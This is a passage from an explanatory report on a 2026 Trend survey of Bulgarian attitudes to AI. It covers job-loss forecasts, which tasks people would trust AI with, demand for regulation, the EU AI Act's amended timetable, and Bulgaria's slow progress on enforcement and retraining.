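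All three studies end in 2025 or earlier. They provide evidence about the first chatbots and coding assistants, but little about the much more capable systems firms could buy in 2026.

### What could happen by 2031?

Trend asked about the next five years, and forecasts for roughly that period range from a small gain in jobs to a disaster. The World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2025*, a survey of more than 1,000 large employers around the world, is at the hopeful end. It predicts that AI and information processing will create 11 million jobs by 2030 and displace 9 million. Employers are well placed to know their own plans, but probably not to foresee inventions that would change those plans.

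Economists at Goldman Sachs estimated in August 2025 that wide adoption of AI would displace 6% to 7% of American workers, with a range of 3% to 14%. They expected the change to take about ten years and most of these people to find other work, so unemployment would rise by only about half a percentage point during that time. The same share of Bulgarian workers would be around 190,000 people, or 19,000 a year. Labour offices placed more than two thirds of that yearly number in jobs last October alone, so on this forecast the country could cope, although the vacancies would not always suit the people displaced.

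Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave a far gloomier forecast in May 2025, warning that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. For Bulgaria, 10% would mean about 300,000 people out of work, nearly three times as many as now. Bulgarian unemployment was higher still in 2001, at close to 20%. Because his company sells AI, Amodei may be exaggerating its power, but he also sees new models before almost anyone else.

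Nearly all of this range is compatible with the answer that AI mainly threatens certain occupations. The 33% of Trend's respondents who saw a serious threat to a large share of jobs would be right only if the outcome were closer to Amodei's forecast.

Current data can't show which of these forecasts is right. An unemployment rate of 3.5% in 2026 is consistent with all of them, because even Amodei's period runs until 2030. The forecasters disagree mainly about how much better AI will get, how quickly firms will reorganise around it, and whether cheaper services will create enough new demand, none of which labour statistics can measure in advance.

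Bulgaria could at least find out early how AI is affecting jobs. Employers must report every new employment contract to the National Revenue Agency, with a code for the occupation. Researchers could combine those records with people's ages to repeat the American payroll study for the whole country and check each quarter whether firms are still hiring 23-year-olds as programmers and call-centre agents. This would also provide much of the study of occupations at risk that Yotova asked for.

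## What would Bulgarians trust AI to do, and how much regulation do they want?

About half of Bulgarians would trust AI with legal advice, but most would not let it treat an illness, manage their savings or drive a car. Some 86% want restrictions on AI, though they disagree on how strict these should be. EU law already contains much of what they want, but its main rules on AI at work don't apply until December 2027, and Bulgaria has not yet decided who will enforce them.

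### Which decisions would people leave to AI?

Trend asked about trust in decisions made entirely by AI. According to Dnes.bg, 51% would "fully" or "rather" trust an AI system with legal advice and help. For the other tasks the article gives the share who would not trust AI: 56% for diagnosing an illness and prescribing treatment, 62% for managing personal savings and investments, and 66% for driving a car without a human driver. (In Vesti.bg's version, the 66% would not get into such a car, which is a little stronger than not trusting it.)

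The 51% is the share who trust AI, while the other three figures are shares who distrust it, so comparing them directly could easily make driverless cars look more popular than legal chatbots. The table converts all four to the same measure. Some entries are only upper limits because the press accounts don't give the share who had no answer.

| Task left entirely to AI | Would trust it | Would not trust it |
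|---|---|---|
| Legal advice and help | 51% | at most 49% |
| Diagnosis and treatment | at most 44% | 56% |
| Managing savings and investments | at most 38% | 62% |
| Driving a car | at most 34% | 66% |

About one person in ten gave no answer to Trend's other questions. If the same was true here, about 34% of respondents would trust AI with medicine, 28% with savings and 24% with driving. Even if everyone answered, trust in AI for legal advice would be at least seven points higher than for medicine, and chance could explain only about four of those points.

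The 51% may include many people whose trust is limited, since it combines full and partial trust and neither article gives separate figures. Someone who would ask ChatGPT whether a landlord can keep a deposit, then check the answer with a cousin who studied law, could choose "rather trust".

### Why is legal advice the exception?

The most likely reason is that people can ignore legal advice from a chatbot. In the other three tasks, the AI itself acts, by prescribing treatment, moving money or driving. Trend could test this explanation by asking about medical and financial advice, or about an AI judge. If trust in medical advice were also around 50%, the result for legal advice would need no explanation specific to law.

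Cost may also matter, since lawyers often charge for a consultation, while an insured patient pays very little to see a family doctor. Without a legal chatbot, many people would get no legal advice.

Low confidence in the courts probably explains at most a small part of Bulgarians' trust in legal AI. In the European Commission's surveys, Bulgarians have long been among the EU citizens least likely to rate their courts as independent. But a chatbot is little help to someone who thinks the judges are corrupt, because the same judges still decide the case. If distrust of institutions made people trust AI, Bulgarians should also be willing to let it manage their savings, since the country had a banking collapse in the 1990s and lost its fourth-largest bank in 2014. Yet 62% would not let AI manage their money. National averages can't rule the explanation out, because they don't show whether the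 people who distrust the courts are the ones who trust legal AI.

Bulgarians might also have heard of legal AI that works. Investor.bg describes Praven Intelekt as Bulgaria's main specialised AI tool for law. In September, Vavova (2026) reported in *Италианската Lexroom купува „Правен Интелект“ и тръгва към ЦИЕ през България* that the Italian company Lexroom was buying all of Praven Intelekt and planned to enter Greece and Poland in early 2027. So legal AI is a business in Bulgaria, but its customers are probably mostly lawyers, and few of Trend's respondents are likely to have used it.

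Ordinary chatbots are a more plausible source of experience, but that experience is a poor explanation for the gap between law and medicine. Bulgarians use chatbots mostly in private life, and BNR reported that Alpha Research's 2025 survey found this in every social group, including the youngest and best educated. The private problems people bring to chatbots include rashes and headaches as well as parking fines and refunds.

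Bad legal advice is also harder to notice than a car crash. In 2023 a judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a document citing court rulings that ChatGPT had made up. If professionals can miss such mistakes, a tenant asking about a lease is likely to miss them too and may keep trusting the source.

The danger of a mistake doesn't fully explain the order of the other three. More people refused AI for savings than for medicine, even though a wrong diagnosis is more likely to kill than a bad investment. Perhaps they were thinking of the fake investment schemes advertised online, many of which claim to use AI.

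### Were the same uses unpopular in 2023?

Self-driving cars and medicine were also the least trusted uses in the 2023 Trend survey, according to BTA, and majorities also rejected AI in education, financial services, accounting and journalism. The press reported no percentages for any of these uses, so we can't tell from the coverage whether distrust has grown or shrunk.

Bulgarians may trust AI in medicine slightly more than before, since more of them now distrust AI with savings than with medicine. But the earlier wording was "financial services", which can include a bank's chatbot. That is much less alarming than an AI in charge of one's savings, so the new wording could account for the whole change.

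In 2023, people found AI most acceptable in call centres and the technology sector, where Bulgarian jobs are also most at risk. Patients who refuse to be treated by a machine give doctors some protection, but call-centre agents have much less because their employers' customers already accepted AI in 2023, and many of those customers live abroad anyway.

### How much regulation do people want?

When Trend offered four answers on regulation, 37% of respondents preferred moderate state regulation aimed mainly at the riskiest uses, 36% wanted strict control and restrictions even if that slows technological progress, and 13% supported a ban on certain kinds of AI. Only 6% wanted maximum freedom to innovate without significant restrictions.

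The first three answers add up to 86%, which is high agreement for a poll on a new technology, but the people who chose them want different things. In total, 49% of respondents chose strict control or a ban, and 43% chose moderate regulation or freedom. The margin of error for that six-point gap is also about six points, so the survey can't establish whether the stricter group is larger.

The wording favored the moderate option, because "moderate" sounds reasonable to almost anyone and only the strict option mentioned a drawback, slower progress. Still, 36% chose the strict option, which suggests that many of them really want strict regulation, although some may not see slower progress in AI as a drawback.

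The options also overlap. A person could want a ban on AI that scores citizens, strict control of AI in hospitals and light rules for everything else, which is roughly how EU law works, but Trend allowed only one answer. The 13% is the share who preferred a ban to the other three answers, and the share who would accept a ban on some kind of AI is surely higher.

### Do more people want restrictions than in 2023?

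BNT reported that in 2023, 57% wanted AI regulated so that it would not endanger people, 19% wanted it banned, and 8% wanted it to develop freely. So 76% favoured some restriction, ten points lower than in 2026.

Most of that increase disappears when people without an answer are excluded. Their share fell from 16% in 2023 to 8% in 2026. Among those who answered, support for restrictions rose only from 90% to 93%. The fall in support for free development, from 8% to 6%, could be chance. Bulgarians seem to have already wanted control of AI in 2023, and the main change is that more of them now have an opinion.

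Support for a ban fell from 19% in 2023 to 13% in 2026, but the two results are not comparable. The 2023 option was to ban AI altogether, and the 2026 option was to ban certain kinds. The milder option should have attracted more people. It attracted fewer, almost certainly because Trend had added an option for strict control, which some of the 2023 respondents who wanted a ban would probably have accepted instead. The drop therefore doesn't show whether hostility to AI has risen or fallen.

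### What does the EU AI Act already do?

The EU's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), applies in Bulgaria without needing a Bulgarian law. It sorts AI systems by the harm they could do. The Act bans a few uses and allows high-risk uses under strict conditions, such as testing, documentation and human oversight. For some other systems, users only have to be told that they are dealing with AI. Most everyday software, such as spam filters, has no special obligations.

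The rules were meant to take effect in stages by August 2027. In July 2026 the EU amended the timetable in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* because the technical standards were late and many countries had been slow to set up supervision. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, and *New application dates high risk AI system rules*, from the leasing industry association Leaseurope, set out the new dates.

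| Rules | Examples | In force from |
|---|---|---|
| First bans | Unfair social scoring, harmful manipulation, reading employees' emotions | 2 February 2025 |
| Transparency | Chatbots must identify themselves, deepfakes need a label | 2 August 2026 |
| New bans | AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses | Hiring, education, credit, law enforcement | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
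| High-risk AI in products | Medical devices | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |

The new bans took effect about six weeks after Trend's interviews. They cover programs built to make such images and general-purpose ones that predictably produce them because the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. Providers of older image and text generators had until the same day to start marking the output as artificial. The other transparency duties began in August as planned, according to *Digital omnibus on AI*, a summary by the law firm COBALT.

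On paper, the 37% who want moderate rules for the riskiest uses have almost what they asked for, and the 13% who want certain kinds of AI banned have had some bans since early 2025. The 36% who want strict control even if it holds back progress have more reason to be disappointed, because the EU gave companies more time when the rules proved burdensome. *Rewriting the rules of AI*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, is right that the Act's basic structure survived, but the strictest rules for permitted systems don't yet apply.

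Trend asked what people preferred, not whether they thought existing law was enough. Many respondents had probably never heard of the Act.

Its categories also don't closely follow Bulgarians' distrust. Driverless cars, which they trust least, fall mostly under separate EU rules on vehicle safety. AI that manages someone's savings isn't on the high-risk list, although AI that decides who gets a loan is. Diagnostic software is often high-risk because it usually counts as a medical device. The law matches public opinion best on legal AI. A system that helps a judge apply the law is high-risk, while a chatbot that explains a lease to a tenant generally isn't.

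### Does the Act protect workers?

The EU AI Act protects Bulgarians from some unfair decisions by AI, but not from losing their jobs to it. Its list of high-risk uses includes recruiting and managing workers. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, a law firm's note on draft guidelines from the European Commission, mentions targeted job adverts, software that filters CVs and systems that evaluate candidates. Union Syndicale's *Worker Protection Under The EU AI ACT*, from a trade union, adds allocating tasks, promotion and dismissal.

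The European Commission interprets this category broadly. Its examples of high-risk AI include a system that recommends jobseekers to employers and vacancies to jobseekers, because the recommendations affect who gets considered. A system remains high-risk even if a human approves its results. An employer can avoid the high-risk rules only if the AI does something minor, such as a narrow clerical or preparatory step.

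If a Sofia outsourcing firm uses AI to rank job applicants, the EU AI Act's high-risk rules will require it, from December 2027, to tell applicants and staff about the system and have someone who understands it oversee it. The Future of Life Institute's *What the EU AI Act Means for Staffing Businesses* explains that a rejected applicant will also be able to ask for the main reasons for the decision. Until then, applicants have to rely on older laws. EU data protection law limits important decisions made without any human involvement, and Bulgaria's anti-discrimination law applies whether a manager or an algorithm is biased.

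If the same firm replaced 300 agents with a chatbot, the chatbot would have to tell callers that it is an AI, but the Act wouldn't require the firm to keep any agents. Bulgarian labour law lets employers cut posts they no longer need, and the Act doesn't change that. The EU's main law on AI therefore does very little for the 44% who named job losses as a concern. As a side effect, stricter rules might slow the spread of AI and save some jobs for a while.

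### How far has Bulgaria got?

EU countries had until 2 August 2025 to name a market surveillance authority, which investigates AI systems and punishes violations, and a notifying authority, which approves the bodies that test certain high-risk systems. By 17 June 2026 nine countries had named both, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the Act. Bulgaria was one of six that had named neither, along with Austria, Belgium, Croatia, Estonia and Greece. Estonia and Austria aren't known for weak administration, so the delay alone doesn't prove that Bulgaria is unusually disorganised.

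In June 2025 the Bulgarian government chose seven bodies to protect fundamental rights in cases involving AI, including the Ombudsman and the General Labour Inspectorate. BTA's *Bulgaria Still Lacks Oversight of High-Risk AI Systems* reported in early 2026 that little had followed. The ministry in charge had drafted a decision to make the Bulgarian Accreditation Service the notifying authority, but had not sent it to the government. A working group on the national rules had not started operating, though its deadline was March. The Finance Ministry had rated a €213,520 project to train officials and build a testing laboratory as a low priority, while the ministry in charge named a shortage of experts as one of its main problems.

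Passing a national law has been just as slow. Members of parliament proposed one on 8 October 2025, but the leading committee did not approve it, according to PAI Platform's *Bill on the Use and Development of Artificial Intelligence*. *AI laws and regulation in Bulgaria*, by the law firm CMS, describes the feedback on a draft bill as negative and the 2020 national AI strategy as rather outdated.

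There are now at least two plans for an AI law. Ten members of parliament, including Bozhidar Bozhanov, submitted a bill on 24 September 2026. Fakti.bg reports that it would divide supervision among existing bodies, such as the central bank for banking and the media council for broadcasting, and set fines of up to 50,000 leva (about €25,600). The maximum under the EU's AI Act is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to Mondaq's *The EU AI Act*, though the fines may cover different offences. The new bill has the same name as the 2025 bill and gives fines in leva, although Bulgaria has used the euro since January 2026, which suggests that the sponsors reused some of the earlier text.

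The government is preparing its own bill, which the minister for innovation and digital transformation, Ivan Vasilev, said on 2 September was nearly ready and should reach parliament by the end of the year, according to News.bg. On 2 December Vitko Valchev, an MP from Progressive Bulgaria, told Nova News that the party would submit a bill after January 2027 that would provide for a supervisor, certification and registers of high-risk systems. If this is the same bill, it is behind schedule. Valchev also promised to ban social scoring, which EU law has banned since February 2025, and said that high-risk systems use forbidden techniques, Fakti.bg reported. This confuses high-risk systems with prohibited ones, since the AI Act allows high-risk systems under conditions.

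A Bulgarian law matters mainly for enforcement. The EU's bans are already binding in Bulgaria, but they do little if no authority is responsible for investigating complaints and issuing fines. Bulgaria still has a year to prepare for the strict rules on hiring and management.

### Is there a plan to retrain workers?

One goal of the September bill, according to the Bulgarian news agency Focus, is to improve the skills of people who work with new technologies, but there is apparently no programme for doing so. The coverage gives no budget, courses or number of places. Such training would mostly help people who keep their jobs and need to learn new software, rather than those who lose their jobs.

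Vasilev's reassurance to state employees was also limited. His ministry is looking for duplicated work that AI could automate, and he said this would not replace people "at this stage".

The July amendment weakened the AI Act's requirement that employers train staff who work with AI. Employers originally had to ensure that these staff understood AI sufficiently, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding. The EU made the change to reduce the burden on companies, especially small ones. Even the original requirement would not have funded retraining for a dismissed call-centre agent, because it covered only people using AI on an employer's behalf.
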